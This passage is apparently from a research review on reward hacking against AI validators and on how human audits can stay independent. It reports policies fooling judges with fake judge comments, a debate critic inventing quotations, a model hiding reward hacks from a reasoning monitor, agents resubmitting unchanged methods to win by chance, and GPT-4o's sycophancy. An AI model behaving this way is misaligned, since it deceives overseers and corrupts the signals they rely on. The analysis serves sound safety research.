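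Lee and colleagues suggest that pass/fail rewards give training signals that are infrequent but too large. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. For Llama on harmful prompts, 92% of groups had equal rewards with the pass/fail reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward. When rewards within a group did differ, their standard deviation was about 0.41 with the pass/fail reward and 0.06 with the probability reward.

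The second half of this explanation is doubtful, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of the difference in size. The reward for a confident false pass is probably more important. With a pass/fail reward, such a response gets 1, the highest possible reward, so its advantage is never negative. Training can therefore make the response more common but never directly discourages it.

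The probability reward can discourage it. Suppose a group contains seven refusals with a $p$ of 0.01 and one harmful answer with a $p$ of 0.05. Jev classifies all eight as safe with high confidence, so the pass/fail reward is the same for each. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusals and 0.95 for the harmful answer. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this difference of 0.04 gives the harmful answer an advantage of about −2.6, which is enough to push the policy away from it.

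This works only if Jev assigns a slightly higher probability of harm to the harmful answers it passes than to refusals, which the study did not test directly. It also works mainly in groups where every response passes. If two of the eight responses were blatantly harmful and Jev caught them, a harmful response that Jev passed would score far above the group's mean, and training would reinforce it under either reward. *Typed Decision Models* reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never go below 0.01. Many safe responses therefore tie, which may be why so many Llama groups had no signal even with the probability reward.

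Evidence from other work on graded rewards is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' ratings from 0 to 10 usually trained better policies than true-or-false marks did. But the division that turns a gap of 0.04 into a strong signal also amplifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the scores were graded and noisy.

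Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide a direct counterexample in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained models to make fewer false statements, using a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the whole response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This reward reduced false claims in long answers by 39.3%, more than a graded factuality score did, and harmed general helpfulness much less. They argue that a graded score gives partial credit for changes of style. However, the graded score came from a different checking procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's form. Their standard for a pass was also strict, whereas Jev's pass/fail reward gave full marks to a response with a 49% probability of harm. Lee and colleagues did not test a stricter pass mark or a scale with three or five levels.

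Their evidence on reward form is also narrow, since they ran the pass/fail version of Jev only on Llama. When gpt-4o-mini supplied the pass/fail verdicts instead, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

Lee and colleagues also split the prompts by topic after seeing the results. In the pass/fail runs, passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, and by a non-significant 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. These results don't show that the problem is confined to health. Only about a tenth of the harmful prompts concerned health, so the others contributed roughly two thirds of the total rise. The second reference judge found no significant change on the health prompts.

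### The human audit

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used the probability reward with a stronger KL penalty and were among the four in which passed harm had not fallen significantly. When the annotators disagreed, the final label came from the one the team had designated.

| Responses | Number labelled | Harmful by the final label |
|---|---|---|
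| Jev and Qwen3Guard both call them safe | 98 | 0.1%, weighted to match the full set |
| Jev confidently passes them, Qwen3Guard flags them | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flags them | 2 | not reported |

The second row matters most because it contains the responses that looked like confident false passes. By the final label, 8 of the 60 were harmful (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%). Qwen3Guard had labelled some of the 60 "controversial" and 18 "unsafe", the category used to measure passed harm. Two of those 18 were harmful. The reference judge therefore overstated passed harm by a factor of between seven and nine. If a harmful label from either annotator is enough, 33.3% of the 60 were harmful and the overstatement falls to a factor of three.

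Qwen3Guard also missed some harm, since two of the responses that it and Jev had both called safe were harmful by the final label. Such cases are rare, but responses that both judges call safe make up most of the output. By a rough calculation, Qwen3Guard missed about as many harmful responses in these runs as it correctly identified among those Jev had passed, a little over 0.1% of responses in each case. Both estimates depend on two responses, so either could be far off.

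Agreement between the two annotators was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. They gave the same verdict on about 85% of the responses that both could judge, so the low kappa partly reflects how few responses were harmful. But they disagreed most on the responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, which the audit was supposed to settle.

In all, 10 confidently passed responses had a final label of harmful. The delegate, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, the same one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that even frontier judges share much of Jev's blind spot. But in none of the 10 cases did both annotators call the response harmful, so it is unclear whether the language models missed real harm or were right to side with the more lenient annotator. The overlap on WildGuardTest, where a majority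 of three people decided each label, is better evidence of a shared blind spot.

The delegate did better where Jev was uncertain, catching 7 of the 9 harmful responses, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones. In the Llama runs where gpt-4o-mini's verdicts replaced Jev's uncertain ones, the policy refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 28.7% before training, and safety did not clearly improve.

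The audit sampled only the end of training, so it cannot confirm that passed harm fell. That conclusion still depends on the reference judges, and it holds only if their error rates stayed about the same while the policy changed. The audit also excluded the pass/fail runs and the WildGuard runs, so no person has checked the outputs behind either sign of escape.

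## Reward designs that keep validator and true quality together

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, replacing a pass/fail reward with a probability changed what the policy learned, even though the validator stayed the same. Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy, make the validator work out its own answer first, give it a critic's objections to read, or update it during training. Each method addresses a different reason why the validator's scores diverge from true quality. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can use an answer key or a test suite to check whether quality improved.

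### Staying near the starting policy

A KL penalty limits distribution shift by keeping the policy near the kind of outputs on which researchers usually measure agreement. According to Lambert, it was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026.

The evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found no benefit beyond stopping early, and Liu and colleagues saw similar hacking at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better result. A small language-model judge scored answers to GSM8K problems from 1 to 5, and a policy trained without any penalty soon learned to fool it with surplus brackets and new HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and a penalty on large gradients gave a better final result. But the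 judge could see the correct answer, which probably left few ways to fool it with ordinary text.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the KL penalty with their chi-squared alternative for a language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The figures are medians over five runs.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
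| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. These results use the best weight for each penalty, chosen using the true reward, which a developer cannot see. That gives the chi-squared penalty a practical advantage, because it performed well over a wider range of weights. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a penalty with a chi-squared term also limited over-optimisation better than KL did.

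These results may be compatible. If a penalty works like early stopping, a heavy one can hold the policy near its best point, while a light one only delays the decline. The weights Liu and colleagues used may all have been too light to prevent the decline with their judge.

What the penalty measures matters more for agents that act over many steps. In the diabetes simulation, penalties on differences in individual actions left the patient no better off than the starting policy did. A chi-squared penalty that also counted differences in the situations the agent reached achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. This penalty needs a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the starting policy's.

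None of these experiments measured harm. The nearest safety evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who used a stronger KL penalty in two Llama runs and found no significant fall in passed harm. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which also preserves more of its original harmful behaviour.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge without an answer key may accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied how far training can exploit this. A Qwen3-4B model wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them itself and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. This self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

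Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the policy answer without reasoning at length. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $F$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $M$ is the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)F - aM \le 1-a$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74. When the policy could reason and got 84% of answers right, the gap was 0.09.

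The new errors were neatly set out answers with wrong arithmetic rather than crude tricks, and they were shorter on average than the old ones. Judges that had played no part in training also accepted them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after self-play |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which supplied the reward | 65% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% |
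| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% |
| Qwen3-4B solves the problem itself, without seeing the answer, and compares | 1.2% → 1.0% |

The strict ensemble of three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run and 65% on average across three runs. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. But the ensemble would have accepted 47% even if their errors had been independent, so most of the failure comes from how many wrong answers each judge accepts on its own. When training used the ensemble as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change.

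Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain did not help much either. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, that rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits its false-pass rate to about 7%.

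Zhou then used the version that never sees the policy's answer as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't rise. The set-up may have had little room for improvement, since training on the answer key raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. The judge also had an unusual advantage, because the same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge and about 20% as the policy, which Zhou had kept from reasoning.

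Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with a judge that was less reliable on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search kept those with the highest combined score from the judge and visible tests. Hidden tests measured correctness. On a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 of 96 candidates in two runs scored well but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Committing first reduced both counts to zero.

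On a duration-parsing task, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution was wrong, so the search favoured functions with the same mistake. Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts in that check, so its success on that task may have been partly luck.

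Gozel and Zhou tested commit-first judging only on mathematics and code, and it is harder to apply to safety. A judge could write its own reply to a distressed user, but another good reply might look nothing like it, and a harmful one might differ by a single sentence. Gozel left subjective tasks out of a survey of evaluation software because committing in advance has no clear meaning for them. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead, but has not tested this. Liu and colleagues' 14B judge had a rubric for each prompt, written in advance by the gold judge, but policies still hacked it. Committing first might help with safety questions that have one right answer, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous with lithium.

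### Debate between a solver and a critic

A judge weaker than the policy may not notice an error. In debate training, a second player criticises the answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

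A solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
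| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the truth, though that figure depends on a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower learning, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

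The critic also learned to sway the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. The team then limited its visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words but left its private reasoning unrestricted. The critic still used bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

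Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because developers discard it after training and keep only the solver. But a false criticism that persuades the judge still lowers the reward for a correct solution. The 150-word limit can also keep the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

Other changes to the game worked less well. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to judge one. A critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. With the weakened judge, letting the solver answer the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge achieved with a critic.

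Two studies that did not train models help explain when a critic is useful. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected among up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions. Selecting for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, but not when they added a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved the judge's verdicts on code and abstract puzzles in three of five model pairings. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

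Checking is the harder condition to meet in safety because a judge can redo a disputed calculation but has no comparable way to settle whether a warning is adequate. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer. The closest they came to a safety test, which they call relatively mild, was instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic.

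### Updating the validator during training

A fixed validator keeps its faults throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model fixed but added penalties as its faults appeared. Every five training steps, a large language model reviewed 32 of the policy's recent outputs and their scores for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one new penalty each time, and the team dropped penalties that the policy no longer triggered. A smaller judge checked every output against the current list, and each bad habit it found lowered the output's reward by 0.5 points.

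The team trained policies for counselling and creative writing. Language models graded the results on outside benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

| Task | Reward model alone, peak → final | With penalties, peak → final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties helped most with this kind of repetition. In counselling, their final advantage was 1.14 points for natural, unformulaic communication and 0.19 for clinical accuracy. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, but the advantage also appeared when two other models did the grading.

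Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model itself. They supplemented its original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found, then trained a policy against the new version. The policy hacked it again, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after, so this measure of agreement barely reflected the change.

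The method needs an extra judge call for every output, and it can't penalize a bad habit until the habit has appeared. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered them. Rare harm would be a bigger problem, because the team accepted a penalty only if the habit showed up in replies to at least two of 16 sampled prompts. A harmful pattern in one reply per thousand would meet that condition in only about 2% of runs of this length, unless training made it more common.

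Counselling has obvious safety implications, but Baldo and colleagues did not test for harm. Liang and colleagues did, though they repaired their reward model once instead of updating it continually. They retrained it on harmful replies that it had scored too highly before training the policy against it, because the old version would have kept rewarding the same harm. They mixed in general data and examples of needless refusal to keep the model useful. The policy became safer on several adversarial benchmarks, as graded by a language model, and kept its general abilities. It is unknown whether new faults would have appeared in a longer run, as they did in the counselling experiment.

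The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a validator that adapt to each other may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the process counteracts this. They still expect AI systems to do most of the judging, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than people can read in time. They think people should design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

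## What makes a human audit independent

If AI systems do most of the judging, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect, human audits have to catch the harm that a validator rewards, and premise 4 of the argument from agreement assumes that they will. But passing an audit is good evidence of safety only if a less safe model would probably have failed. Several ordinary practices make such a failure less likely, such as training the model on what the auditors object to, retraining it until a version passes, or showing the auditors the validator's scores.

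### Four conditions

An audit is independent of the validator and the developer if it meets four conditions.

1. The auditors' labels never enter the reward.
2. The people who tune the validator do not know the audit's sample or questions.
3. The auditors neither see the validator's verdicts nor rely on them.
4. The auditors can report findings that hurt the developer.

A company's own staff could meet all but the last of these fairly easily, and an outside firm could fail all four.

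Audit labels can enter the reward when a developer fixes a fault that the audit found. Suppose auditors read 500 replies and find 12 that help someone track a partner's phone. The developer adds those 12 to the reward model's training data and trains again. At the next audit, the same people look for the same fault and find nothing. This could mean that the policy has stopped helping stalkers, or that it has learned to avoid the phrasings these auditors notice. Developers should act on what an audit finds, but once they have trained on its labels, they should treat those labels as used up and collect new ones, preferably from other people.

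Knowing the questions in advance also weakens an audit, even when nobody intends to cheat. A team that expects 300 English prompts about weapons and self-harm will tune its validator on prompts like those, and the auditors will learn little about how it performs in other languages or on other subjects. Mu and colleagues had a similar problem because they tuned their grader on the Gold set they also used to measure its accuracy.

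An auditor who sees "safe, 0.98" beside a reply will probably read it faster and object less readily. If the independent reader in the earlier example, who caught 35 of a validator's 50 false passes, deferred to the displayed verdict half the time, they would catch only 17 or 18. The verdicts can also affect an audit by determining which replies people read, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people labelled only what a first judge had flagged. Lee and colleagues' audit avoided this problem by including responses that Jev had passed. A second automated judge is a poor substitute for a person who hasn't seen the verdict, because automated judges share many blind spots. That person can still be wrong, since training can produce outputs that mislead people too.

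The fourth condition is that the developer must not control which audits are published. Suppose a developer commissions ten audits, three find serious faults, and the contracts let the developer publish only the other seven. The public would be misled even though all seven reports could be accurate.

### Checking with a detector and training against it

A simple model in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) shows why audit labels should be kept out of the reward. A misalignment detector is any test for whether a model has goals or habits its developers did not want, so a human audit is one.

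Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

One strategy is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott expects that a model trained this way and passing the test would still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned, because training would make the small change from detectable to undetectable misalignment. This is a judgement about how training behaves, as MacDermott acknowledges, and doesn't follow from the numbers alone.

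The other strategy is to save the test for the end, throw away any model that fails and train a new one from another idea chosen at random. Here the answer does follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The test is the same in both strategies, but the chance of an aligned model is five times higher in the second. Only 18% of models pass, though, so the developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that does.

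MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but if a poster first announces the sentence and the prize, the money will go to the first passer-by who looks up the translation. The poster also breaks the second condition, since it reveals the question in advance.

Checking is better than training against the detector in this model, but it may still not be good enough. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then

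$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 2 = \frac{2}{99}$$

which is a probability of 2 in 101, or about 2%. A pass has doubled the chance and left it very low. MacDermott suggests combining several decent detectors whose errors are independent. Passing five tests of this strength would raise the chance to 32 in 131, or about 24%. Five tests that all made the same errors would leave it at 2%.

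Google has since reported a case from a real training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report. Over the run, language about hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

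If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have seen a steep improvement while silent hacking quadrupled. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the reward, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open, although the rise in hacking may have come from the rest of the training.

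A human auditor who relied on the model's reasoning would have been in the same position as the automated monitor, even if the reward had never used human labels. The first condition therefore has to cover the evidence auditors use as well as their labels.

### The case for training against some detectors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that developers should be more willing to train against detectors. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Its author says developers already do this with RLHF, and thinks today's models are fairly well aligned in most ordinary use. A rule against all such training would forbid methods that seem to have worked.

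The essay mainly argues for using several detectors at once. Each one misses some misbehaviour, but a model trained against all of them can avoid a penalty only for misbehaviour that every detector misses. If the detectors are strong and differ enough, that misbehaviour may be so hard to learn that the model learns good behaviour instead. The essay also recommends responses other than a penalty. For example, when a detector finds a fault, a language model could describe it in general terms, and the developer could train the policy on a principle that rules out all faults of that kind.

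The evidence is mixed. In one experiment the essay cites, lie detectors could induce either honesty or evasion. In another, OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor detected signs of reward hacking in its reasoning, and the model learned to hack without making it obvious there. Training against all three judges in Zhou's ensemble at once also led each of them to accept more wrong answers. Those judges were neither very strong nor very different from one another, so the result doesn't refute the essay, but developers would need some way to tell whether their own detectors are different enough.

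A critic in the comments argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who train against a detector, because when the detector stops finding a fault after such training, the obvious explanation is that the fault is still there. The essay's author replies that people can also reason about which training set-ups are likely to teach concealment, but admits that this is not a rigorous method. The discussion suggests a useful experiment, which is to train against one detector and then measure how much worse the others become at finding the remaining misbehaviour.

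*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, questions whether any test is entirely separate from training. Almost every training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, so a developer who has never trained on a particular detector may still have trained on something similar. The reply recommends deciding which measures to train on and which to hold back, because how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards depends on the measures held back.

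So even the defenders of training against detectors want to keep some detectors out of training. Human audits are a natural choice because people are too slow to score every output anyway, so the developer loses little by holding audits out, and because people's errors differ from a classifier's at least some of the time.

### Retraining until the audit passes

A developer who never trains on the auditors' labels can still optimize against the audit by changing, retraining and resubmitting a model until a version passes. MacDermott's second strategy works this way, and it avoids the problem only because each new model comes from an independent idea.

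One commenter on MacDermott's post doubted that real alignment ideas would succeed or fail independently, since many would work if alignment is easy and hardly any would if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that the strategy matters only when some ideas work and others don't.

An extreme version shows what this does to an audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The test is as accurate as before, and its errors on different models are independent. If the developer may submit up to $k$ models, the chance that the one that passes is aligned is

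$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - 0.1^k)}{0.1\,(1 - 0.1^k) + 0.9\,(1 - 0.9^k)}$$

| Attempts allowed | Independent ideas | All ideas work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% |

If no idea works, every attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to pass, and there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass within ten attempts. With no limit on attempts, some model will always pass eventually, so passing is not evidence that a model is aligned.

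Successive versions of a commercial model usually share their data, their validator and much of their training, so the right-hand column is probably closer to practice than the middle one. A limit on attempts keeps a pass informative. The developer should also report how many versions failed, since a pass at the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass at the tenth. Once the attempts run out, the developer should have to change something that plausibly caused the failures, such as the validator, rather than make another small adjustment, before being allowed more attempts.

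The table covers the case where the developer learns only whether a model passed. In practice, auditors usually explain what went wrong. If they reuse the same 200 prompts, the developer can repair the policy's replies to those prompts and leave the underlying fault in place. Fresh prompts prevent this but don't prevent lucky passes, so an audit needs both fresh samples and a limit on the number of attempts. Auditors can also describe the kind of harm they found without sharing the exact replies, although this makes honest repairs slower.

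*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows how to keep track of which tests a search has used up. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open-weight models out of faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For nine of the ten faults, the agents tried about 150 to 220 methods, enough that some would score well by luck.

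The study therefore used three kinds of test.

| Test | What the agents knew | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per fault | names and scores, but no test questions | as the target of the search |
| One held-out benchmark per fault | nothing | to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and converses with the model | nothing | as a final test, which played no part in the choice |

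Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose a method, so they do not count it as the final test of that method. A developer who uses audit results to pick the best of several models should likewise commission a new audit as the final test of the chosen model.

The improvements mostly generalised. For all ten faults, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods also beat the untrained model under Petri for almost every fault and conversation length. However, searching on a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalised. In a side experiment, the agents had to find more novel methods. The novel method for sycophancy scored at least as well as the usual ones on the target benchmarks but worse under Petri, a weakness that the benchmarks alone would not have shown.

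The team also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, although it had never seen the test questions. Only resubmission worked, and just one resubmitted method reached the top three for its fault. A human team that reruns an audit after a narrow failure does much the same thing, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

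These tests were less independent than a good human audit would be. Each held-out benchmark deliberately tested the same mechanism as the target benchmarks, so a fix for lying under pressure could pass the held-out test without stopping a model from lying on instruction. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was a different set of games from the same collection. Petri relies on language models, which may share blind spots with the judges that scored some of the benchmarks.

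In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. As measured by Petri, the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search selected for high Petri scores, the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results were. People reading fresh outputs could help show how much of the improvement is real.

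### Findings that nobody acts on

An audit can find a problem and still change nothing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that reached users in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

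Before the launch, OpenAI's in-house experts talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy either. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

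The favourable user metrics were not fully independent of the training reward. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one of their measures. A policy trained to earn more approval should get more of it in such a test, whether or not it serves users better. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The testers' impressions were apparently not part of the reward, so OpenAI should have given them more weight relative to the ratings.

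The disagreement between OpenAI's testers and its A/B results was a good reason to investigate before launching, for example by having people label a few hundred replies to users who were angry or mistaken, though this is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped every launch for a vague complaint would release very little. OpenAI has since promised to let such qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results are good, which gives its testers more influence, although the company still makes the final decision.

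Outside auditors have their own reputations to protect, but they depend on the developer for access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reported that most outside assessments relied on publicly available information and products. Developers who granted more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation risks, but the fact that such testing took place does not show who controlled its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to see training processes and internal records. They also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract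 terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Under their proposal, developers could correct factual errors and publish redacted summaries, while their boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Access to training is especially important when a validator is used as a reward, because an auditor who sees only the released product cannot check what the policy is learning to write while the run can still be stopped.

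## What an audit can detect, and with how many samples

Auditors can read only a small sample of what a policy writes during training. The size and composition of that sample determine which kinds of divergence they can find.

### Choosing the outputs

Divergence is a change over time, so auditors need outputs from several points in the run, including the starting policy. A sample from the end alone can show that the policy has a recurring flaw, but not that training caused it. The mix of prompts should be the same at every point, and the labellers should not know which step an output came from.

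Wang and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on CHERRL, their environment with planted biases. Five of them rated how visible the planted exploit was in 120 shuffled responses from before, around and after its onset. For every response, at least three of the five gave the same rating, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90. But the raters knew which exploit to look for, and habits such as self-praise are easy to spot.

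Most of the labels should go to outputs that the validator passes, since these include the harmful outputs that training may reinforce. Among the passed outputs, auditors can oversample those that a reference judge flags, because harm is probably more common there. They then have to weight each group by its true size to correct for the oversampling. The table uses invented figures for 100,000 outputs from one stage of training.

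| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator passes, reference judge flags | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Validator and reference judge both pass | 90,000 | 300 | 1 (0.33%) | 300 |
| Validator rejects | 8,000 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 7,200 |

People found 61 harmful outputs among the 500 passes they read, or 12.2%. The weighted estimate is 900 out of 92,000 passes, or about 1.0%, so an auditor who forgot to reweight would overstate the rate twelvefold. The last row shows that the validator misses about 900 of 8,100 harmful outputs, or 11%.

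The weakest figure in the table is the 300 in the second row, because it depends on a single output. The 95% interval for one harmful output in 300 runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the true number could be anywhere from 8 to about 1,700. Reading more of the flagged outputs would not narrow this range. For the most precise total, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to

$$N_h \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

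where $N_h$ is the group's size and $p_h$ is its rate of harm, which auditors have to guess from a pilot sample. Here, about 75 of the 500 labels would go to the flagged passes and 425 to the others. The flagged passes would still get about seven times their proportional share, and the audit would be as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 passes.

Several replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of replies to different prompts. If auditors read $m$ replies to each prompt and the correlation between labels for the same prompt is $\rho$, then $n$ labels are worth only

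$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

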